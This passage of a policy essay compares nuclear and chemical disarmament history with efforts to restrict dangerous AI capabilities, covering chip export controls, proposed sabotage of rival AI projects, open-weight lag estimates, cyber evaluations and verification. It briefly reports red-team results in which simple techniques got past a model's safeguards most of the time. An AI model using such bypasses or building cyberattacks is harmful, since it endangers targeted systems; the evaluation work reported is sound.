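*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) helps explain why such promises are so hard to make believable. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, but the two problems it describes apply to other promises too. In a *power shift*, the side that made the promise becomes so much stronger that the penalty for breaking it looks trivial. In a *type shift*, new people take over, or the same people come to want different things. Russia had undergone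 both by 2022. It was stronger than in 1994, when it was poor, and Vladimir Putin had replaced Boris Yeltsin as president.

These two cases seem to have lowered *q* and raised *r* in the minds of later leaders, but it is hard to measure how much they damaged later bargains. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya as proof that disarmament deals were a trick to make a country easier to attack. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb five years earlier, though, and would have welcomed any excuse to keep its weapons.

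### The record across many countries

Famous cases are a biased sample, because a threat that deters a state from starting a weapons programme leaves little for historians to write about. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) makes this argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a separate record of American sanctions. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when new laws made the threat of American sanctions credible, sanctions have been poor at stopping programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting them. States that depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, and they avoided pursuing nuclear weapons. The governments that still started programmes were therefore mostly isolated ones, which were best able to withstand sanctions.

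This fits the inequality. Before a programme starts, no one has spent years on it or built a career in it, so *V* is lower and a smaller threat is enough. The finding's weakness is that deterrence has to be inferred from programmes that did not happen. Dependent states also tended to have American protection, which gave them another reason not to want a bomb.

For programmes that already exist, Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) is more directly relevant. It draws on interviews, case studies and statistics on states with nuclear weapons activity since 1945. Mehta finds that states are more likely to stop when outsiders offer rewards, such as help with civilian nuclear power, while the threat of military force remains in the background. One would expect this from the inequality, though governments may offer rewards mainly to states that already seem willing to stop.

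*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that military attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 sometimes delayed programmes, but in conditions that later attackers could not count on. The attacks ranged from Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor, and most took place during wars. An attack can delay a programme by destroying something the target needs, and can also make foreign suppliers more cautious. A programme with one exposed reactor and a foreign supplier is much easier to set back than one with several protected sites and its own engineers.

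Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the most frequently cited case, may have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The strike forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also made Saddam Hussein much more determined, which raised *V* in the model.

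### Iran: an agreement, then force

Outsiders have tried almost every form of leverage on Iran. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium and promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years. It also accepted unusually close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the agreement increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

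The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had real weaknesses. As critics pointed out, its main limits would expire, and Iran kept its know-how and some of its centrifuges. But the deal ended because President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

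Israel and the United States then turned to force, bombing Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 they struck again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The 2025 attacks left much of the nuclear programme in ruins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). But outsiders no longer know what is left. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have been unable to since the first strikes.

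Inspectors have been inside only one Iranian facility since then, the Bushehr power station, which nobody considers the main worry. One enrichment plant at Isfahan has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit. The agency says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Diplomacy has continued intermittently. In June 2026 Trump said a memorandum of understanding could be days away, though Iran's highly enriched uranium was still in dispute (Times of Oman, *Iran-US deal*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss a return to monitoring while Trump was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear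 facilities. On 1 December Trump said that he no longer wanted an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". By then the talks had stalled and an American naval blockade was in place, according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*.

The agreement produced reductions that inspectors could confirm, until one of the parties withdrew. The strikes did more physical damage, and their defenders can reasonably say that Iran was already enriching uranium to 60% before they began. The strikes may well have delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon, but they made it harder to know that Iran couldn't build one.

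The attacks also used up much of the leverage. Iran has already suffered the cost that outsiders had threatened, so more of the same frightens it less, and it has little reason to think that giving way would make the attacks stop. In the revised inequality, *r* has moved close to *p*, so the threat has almost no effect however large *C* is. In its message to the IAEA, Iran in effect demanded a lower *r* before it will discuss inspections. Trump's statement removes *R* as well.

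### Chips as a lever

AI developers depend on a few companies for their chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their smallest features. Someone who wants to train a leading model therefore has few other places to get chips if the United States and its allies block sales.

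*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should know where every advanced chip is. It proposes tracking shipments and stocks, and adding a feature that lets a chip report its location.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but not very steadily. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Around the start of 2026 it approved sales of the more powerful H200, on conditions that included adequate supply at home. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.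 The Chinese government then restricted the purchases, according to an August filing by Nvidia. In November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 and some other chips to China. The United States still bars China from buying the company's most advanced chips.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in a third country and using them over the internet. Some chips may have reached China itself. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer, of diverting chips there, which both companies deny. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. He was more guarded when members of Congress questioned him in private on 1 December 2026. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, he acknowledged seeing reports of smuggling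 and did not deny that it had happened. The headline of Gioino (2026), *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, goes further and says he admitted that some chips had ended up in China. The transcript is not public, so the more cautious version is safer for now.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them. Data centres already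 above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Given Miller's finding, the threat alone may be enough, because these countries trade heavily with the United States and have no great stake in Chinese AI companies.

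China is a much harder target, and Americans disagree about whether to sell to it at all. Huang argues that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales keep China reliant on American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, likened this to a drug dealer's strategy of getting a customer hooked in order to have power over them later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it won't work. China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever happens, he wrote in January, and American chips would only help it through the years that this takes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. (Both men have money at stake. Nvidia would earn a great deal in China, and Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.)

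China's restrictions on buying the H200 are evidence for Amodei's side, since a government that limits its purchases is trying not to become dependent on American chips. Huang is probably right that controls encourage Chinese substitutes. Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) say that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power, while demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so the admission about computing power is more notable than the prediction about domestic chips. Sales and bans both seem likely to reduce US leverage over time, so what matters in practice is how much the United States can get for that leverage while it lasts.

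So far Washington has mostly used the controls to deny China computing power, without asking for anything in return. It could instead offer China better chips in exchange for keeping the weights of its most dangerous models private. But the offer would have to be credible, and Washington has spent two years banning, allowing and restricting the same company's chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably put *q* fairly low.

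### Threatening to sabotage the other side's AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose a form of leverage that needs no trade. They argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Since every state can foresee this, each should hold back. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

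The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would start by spying on the project. It might then have insiders or hackers damage the training process, disguising the damage as ordinary faults. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building or threaten something else the rival valued. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

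They expect this balance to need active maintenance. They want rivals to agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, build large data centres away from cities, and open them to enough inspection that nobody bombs one used only for ordinary services such as chatbots.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state has to detect a dangerous project in advance, and that signs such as chips and data centres can mislead it into attacking a harmless project or missing a dangerous one. An AI project has no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable, whereas a launched missile is hard to mistake for anything else.

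Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree greatly about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. It also isn't clear that AI could give one country the overwhelming advantage that would justify such an attack, since that country would still have to survive its rivals' nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might instead reassure its rivals, for example by making public commitments that it would suffer for breaking. They concede that this would be very difficult if the rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage. But if the rivals are unsure, which is more realistic, modest reassurance might be enough.

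In the inequality, *C* is large but *p* is doubtful, because the United States and China would each have to believe that the other would risk a war between nuclear powers over a training run. The quieter methods are easier to believe in, but they don't deter very well, because a developer that blames a software bug for its model's failure learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

Iran offers a partial test of sabotage as leverage, and the results are not reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their quiet methods to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium afterward. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iran shut most inspectors out. China or the United States might respond differently to a threat that nobody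 had yet carried out, but a government that fears an attack has a reason to hide what it has.

### Holders that already have the weights

Most of this leverage applies to the next model a holder tries to train. Sabotage can ruin a training run, and chip controls can make one slower and more expensive, but neither takes away the weights of a model that someone already has. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and for terrorists and other small groups they rely on keeping weights and chips out of reach.

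Chip controls limit how many copies a holder of weights can run at once and how much further it can train them. But one server with eight H200 chips can run many of the largest open-weight models, and the November rule applies only from about 95 times that amount. Attempts at AISI's hardest cyber range were cheap, so a holder of comparable weights would not need a large data centre to attack one company. Chip controls would more seriously hinder someone trying to attack thousands of companies at once.

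The inequality still applies reasonably well to a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. The company has a name, an address and customers, so its government can find and punish it, which is why an order could take two Anthropic models offline. The inequality applies less well to a foreign government that has stolen weights. Outsiders could threaten sanctions, but that government can deny having the weights, or agree to delete them and keep a copy.

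Outsiders have almost no leverage over the holders of published weights. They don't know who most of the holders are, so they can't threaten them, and *p* is close to zero. Paying holders to delete the file makes little sense either, because anyone could download it, collect the reward for deleting it and download it again. Every holder would also have to agree. If there were 1,000 holders and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all would accept is about 1 in 23,000. Real holders would be less willing, and a popular model has far more of them.

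## Timing: planning before the capability spreads

Anyone who wants to restrict a model has to deal with only one company before the developer publishes it, but may face thousands of holders soon afterwards. Weapons programmes spread far more slowly, but they too have been easier to stop early. This is partly reflected in Miller's finding that sanctions deter new programmes better than they end old ones.

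North Korea's nuclear program became harder to contain as it grew. In 1994 the country had one small working reactor and perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, although North Korea secretly sought enrichment equipment during that time. It has since tested at least six bombs and by common estimates has around 50 warheads, and no later agreement has produced a lasting freeze.

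Part of the difference is that more people stand to lose from ending an older programme. The officials who funded it would have to explain the waste, and the people who work on it resist closure, as South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation did. Sweden had no finished weapons, so no one's career depended on maintaining them. Stopping early also leaves less latency, because the staff have learned less about how to build weapons.

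An AI model can go through the same stages in a year or two. At first the developer has a plan and some rented chips. After training, the developer has spent perhaps $100 million and wants a return. Once the model is on sale, customers build products on it and will complain if it disappears. Publishing the model then adds all the holders at once.

### Soviet weapons after 1991

Acting early requires preparation, and the best example is the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. In 1991 the Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads and was falling apart. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Campbell, Carter and colleagues, 1991), a Harvard study, warned that the collapse could leave warheads, materials and scientists without proper control. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar used its findings to persuade colleagues who had been reluctant to send aid to an enemy. Congress passed their bill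 in November 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

The law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget, initially, on another country's weapons. To get access to Russian missile bases, the United States also needed an agreement with Russia. That agreement, signed in June 1992, covered access and who would pay if something went wrong. Spending was slow for the first two years while officials negotiated further agreements and hired contractors. If Congress had waited for a disaster before acting, these negotiations and delays would have come after the disaster.

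Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 long-range land-based missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. A related centre in Moscow paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge.

Planners also had to decide where the dangerous material would go. In 1993 Kazakhstan told American diplomats about some 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a poorly guarded factory, enough for about two dozen bombs. In the autumn of 1994 a team of 31 Americans spent several weeks repacking it, and military aircraft flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government already had a plant that could store it. Libya's centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge ten years later. In 1993 the United States also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian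 warheads, diluted into fuel for American power stations so that it could no longer be used in a bomb. The deliveries took 20 years.

The programme did not prevent every theft. In 1992, before much of the money had arrived, an engineer at a Russian institute in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The police found him more or less by accident. The work also depended on the Russian government's support, and Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013.

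### Syria and Iraq

That same year, American planning for a different arsenal proved useful. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400, by the American count). The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body.

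The American government struggled to find a country that would host the destruction of the chemicals. Its first choice, Albania, refused after street protests. But the Pentagon had started building a transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents early in 2013, about half a year before the attack. Technicians installed two of these units on an American cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. Danish and Norwegian ships took the chemicals out of the Syrian port of Latakia between January and June 2014, several months behind schedule. That summer the *Cape Ray*'s crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea in six weeks. Plants in several countries handled the rest.

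The removal covered only what Syria had declared. Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents that did not match the declaration, which Syria amended more than a dozen times. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 further sites might have been involved in his chemical weapons work. The planning could not make Assad declare everything, but it worked very well on the chemicals planners knew about. Without it, 1,300 tonnes of them would probably have stayed in a country at civil war.

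Ten years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq to remove its supposed weapons of mass destruction, but it had planned poorly for guarding the sites where they might be. A few months before the war, the army assigned the search to the headquarters of an artillery brigade. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, the IAEA had more than 500 tonnes of uranium under seal. Looters broke in during April 2003, and local people emptied barrels of uranium compounds onto the ground to use the barrels for water. At another site, Al Qaqaa, about 340 tonnes of high explosives disappeared, some of it suitable for setting off a nuclear bomb.

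The consequences could have been much worse. The IAEA recovered nearly all the uranium at Tuwaitha, and none of it was enriched enough for a bomb. But the agency had known for years exactly where the material was, and had asked for it to be protected. The Americans had about 150,000 troops in the region and months to prepare, but no unit had orders to guard the site.

### How quickly the cost of a capability falls

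How much time governments have to prepare for a dangerous AI capability depends on how it spreads. One limit is that other developers can rebuild the capability independently, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year as methods become more efficient and chips improve.

Suppose a capability costs *C* to reproduce today and this cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. Someone with a budget of *B* can afford it once *C*/*g*ᵗ = *B*, and solving for *t* gives

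*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that costs $100 million and a group with $1 million to spend. The ratio is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. If the cost falls threefold each year, the group must wait 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. The table adds a richer group and a more expensive model.

| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | $100 million model, $1 million budget | $100 million model, $10 million budget | $1 billion model, $1 million budget |
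|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

How much time governments have depends much more on *g* than on the price of the model. If the model costs ten times as much, they get about two more years at a *g* of 3, but less than seven more months at a *g* of 60.

Researchers' estimates of *g* differ by a factor of 20. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, puts the figure at roughly 6, with a wide margin of error. The highest estimate, a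 tentative 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by Aaron Scher, one of the two researchers behind the proposal for an international halt.

These studies measure somewhat different things. Studies of text prediction leave out the further training that makes recent models good at mathematics and programming. Comparisons of finished models include that training, along with whatever the later developer gained from distillation or from knowing what had already worked. The higher figures therefore describe followers, including the people who worry governments most, better than a developer working alone.

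The estimate of *g* also depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates of the computing power used to train each model alongside its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4, from 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the computing power. That implies a *g* of at least 2.8. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1/86 of the computing power, which would imply a *g* in the thousands. The second figure is not credible, because the computing estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and the model may have been trained inefficiently.

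The formula also assumes that the group can rent chips and has people who know how to train a model, and that the better methods become public. A criminal gang with $1 million may have none of these. Even so, a *g* of 3 seems more like a lower bound than a best guess, because it comes from older models and mostly leaves out the falling price of chips.

### Publication is faster

The gang doesn't have to train anything if a well-funded company publishes a good enough model first. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Recent estimates are in months.

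Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged hosted models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which no hosted model had been clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the hosted one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

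Even six months may be too short an estimate of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Hosted developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so those models don't get scores. And the index covers general ability, so an open model could match a hosted one on average while being worse, or better, at dangerous capabilities.

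In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly measured the lag in one dangerous capability, cyberattacks, by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

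AISI regards the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they looked. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone with the weaker model could afford many more attempts.

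The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, reached much the same result with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber abilities, and with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall abilities. It also illustrates the problem with public tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public set of programming problems, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a private set, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

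The nonprofit SaferAI has also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, gives the gist, but both halves need qualifying. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the hosted models of the previous winter, but not with the best ones. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it scored 21, while the hosted Claude Mythos Preview scored 57. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to do the practical work of building an attack without saying that the purpose was criminal. Neither refusal result shows much about how the published weights would behave after someone had stripped out the refusals.

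None of these studies could predict what would happen next. In July, AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another new Chinese model, was well below the best hosted models. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. An independent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't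 mean that the lag is growing again.

The lag is similar for other skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. It also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best hosted models within a year. The second finding matters for enforcement because a model that runs at home doesn't need a data centre that someone could inspect.

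A reasonable planning figure is four to seven months before a capability that a hosted model already has appears in an open-weight model, and a year or more before a small group can train its own model to have it. Removing Syria's declared chemicals took just over nine months from the agreement to the last shipment, even though the equipment was already built. The flight out of Kazakhstan came nearly three years after the law that founded the American programme for Soviet weapons. A government that starts drafting its plan when a hosted model first shows a dangerous capability will probably not finish before an open-weight model has it too.

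### What could be ready for AI

A government can set *trigger levels*, which are test results that automatically lead to some action, such as notifying an agency or holding back a release for 60 days. A trigger has to go off well before the danger arrives. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if defenders need six months to prepare, the trigger should be set at tasks about 40% as long as those that would cause alarm. If progress speeds up, a trigger set there would go off too late.

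Someone also needs the authority to act when the trigger is met. The American arrangements have a gap here. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk before release covers some hosted models but not yet open-weight ones. Review before release matters most for open-weight models.

For now, such a pause depends on the developer. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. It's unclear how much this achieved. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But a delay can be useful even if the safeguards are poor, provided that someone else has planned how to use it, for example by giving defenders early access to a comparable model.

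*Emergency contacts* are easy to set up by comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. For AI, the list would include the security teams of the main developers, the sites that distribute weights, the large cloud companies, and an official in each government who can make decisions at night. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September could be a start, if the people at both ends know what they are allowed to say.

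Money may be the hardest part. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the American government promise to buy open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars, far more than Nunn and Lugar started with. He proposes the purchases because he expects that a US ban on open-weight models would remove the American competition to Chinese ones, which people everywhere could still download. If he is right, early action by one government could fail even if it was well planned.

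### Acting on weak evidence

The more basic objection to acting early is that nobody knows yet whether the danger is real. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but it is hard to tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult.

AI has already had at least one false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The invasion of Iraq is a much more serious warning about acting early, because it was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

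The objection is strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to undo. A war is both, and a permanent ban on publishing models would at least be expensive. The objection is much weaker against a contact list, a trained team or a law that lets an agency ask for a delay, because these cost little if the danger never comes. The Pentagon's transportable plant, for example, would have been a minor waste of money if Syria had kept its chemicals.

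A short delay before publication falls somewhere between the two. If the fear proves wrong, the developer can still publish a few months later, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken publication. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a delay than for a ban. But delays also have drawbacks. Defenders and researchers go without the model, a foreign competitor may publish first, and an agency that nobody blames for waiting could easily keep extending the delay. Setting a fixed end date, which the agency could extend only by showing test results that justify it, would address the last problem but not the other two.

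## Verification: knowing that a capability is gone

A government that gives up a weapon usually expects something in return, which it will get only if others believe the weapon is gone. If they can't check, some will assume it still exists and keep up their sanctions or their own weapons programmes. The government then has little reason to stay disarmed, even if it disarmed honestly. Poor checking also lets a government that cheated collect the reward and keep the weapon. In the bargain described earlier, poor checking lowers *q*, the chance that the reward arrives, and raises *r*, the chance that the penalty arrives anyway.

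Inspections can warn others that a rollback is being reversed, but they can't make it permanent. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), which compares six arms control agreements, quotes one standard under which a country has disarmed irreversibly enough if it can't rearm without others finding out. The article also notes that nearly all arms control agreements let members withdraw, and finds that the more flexible ones have tended to last longer.

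### South Africa's records

When South Africa joined the NPT, it had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. According to a U.S. congressional document, the declaration included the uranium from its dismantled bombs, though South Africa had not yet admitted to building any. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium and confirm that it was there, but it was harder to find out whether South Africa had any more.

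One method is to calculate how much the enrichment plant could have made. About 0.711% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. The plant divides its feed into a little enriched product and a lot of waste, called *tails*, and all the uranium-235 that goes in has to end up in one or the other. If *F* is the amount of feed, *x* the share of uranium-235 in the product and *w* the share in the tails, the amount of product is

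*P* = *F* × (0.711% − *w*) / (*x* − *w*)

A plant that enriches 100 tonnes of natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 makes about 458 kilograms of product if the waste, called tails, contains 0.3% uranium-235, and about 347 kilograms if it contains 0.4%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the tails figure could therefore hide about 111 kilograms, roughly enough for two of South Africa's bombs.

South Africa did not track its enrichment waste, or tails, very carefully. In a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the operators attached no value to the tails and hauled them away, which made a uranium-235 balance impossible. But according to a 1992 IAEA report, the agency's team did calculate such balances. Perhaps the results were not precise enough.

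The plant's history also made verification harder. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), the plant ran from 1977 to early 1990, had operational problems and produced less weapons-grade uranium than expected. This was true, but a government hiding enough uranium for a few bombs would have given the same account.

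The inspection succeeded because the plant's operators had broken the rules and kept 15 years of detailed records. Inspectors used these to reconstruct what the plant had been doing and how much it could have made. They also had to rule out forgery. South Africa would not let the records leave the country, but it allowed the inspectors to take samples. Former inspectors told PNNL that the FBI and agencies from other countries independently dated the paper and ink, and that all of them got the right dates.

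After President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and asked it to assess the former programme as well (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Nuclear Verification in South Africa*, 1995). According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the agency had concluded by September that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. It was still checking the less enriched uranium.

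"Consistent with" is weaker than proof, but few people have seriously doubted the result. South Africa had good reasons to want to be believed, and it gave access to its closed plants as well as its files. A government that had burned its records, even for innocent reasons, would have found it much harder to convince anyone.

### Iraq and the problem of finding nothing

Iraq did almost exactly that in the summer of 1991, after losing the Gulf War. It secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without telling the UN inspectors who had come to supervise their destruction, and it could produce few documents afterwards. It also continued to lie, hiding most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude from evidence that emerged after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its programmes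 by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq reassured few people in Washington, partly because a search that would probably miss a hidden programme is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden programme. If inspectors would find such a programme nine times out of ten, an unsuccessful search reduces that chance to about 9%. If they would find it only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%. Iraq had been so good at hiding things that American intelligence agencies expected to find little evidence. They concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing banned weapons, and the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption.

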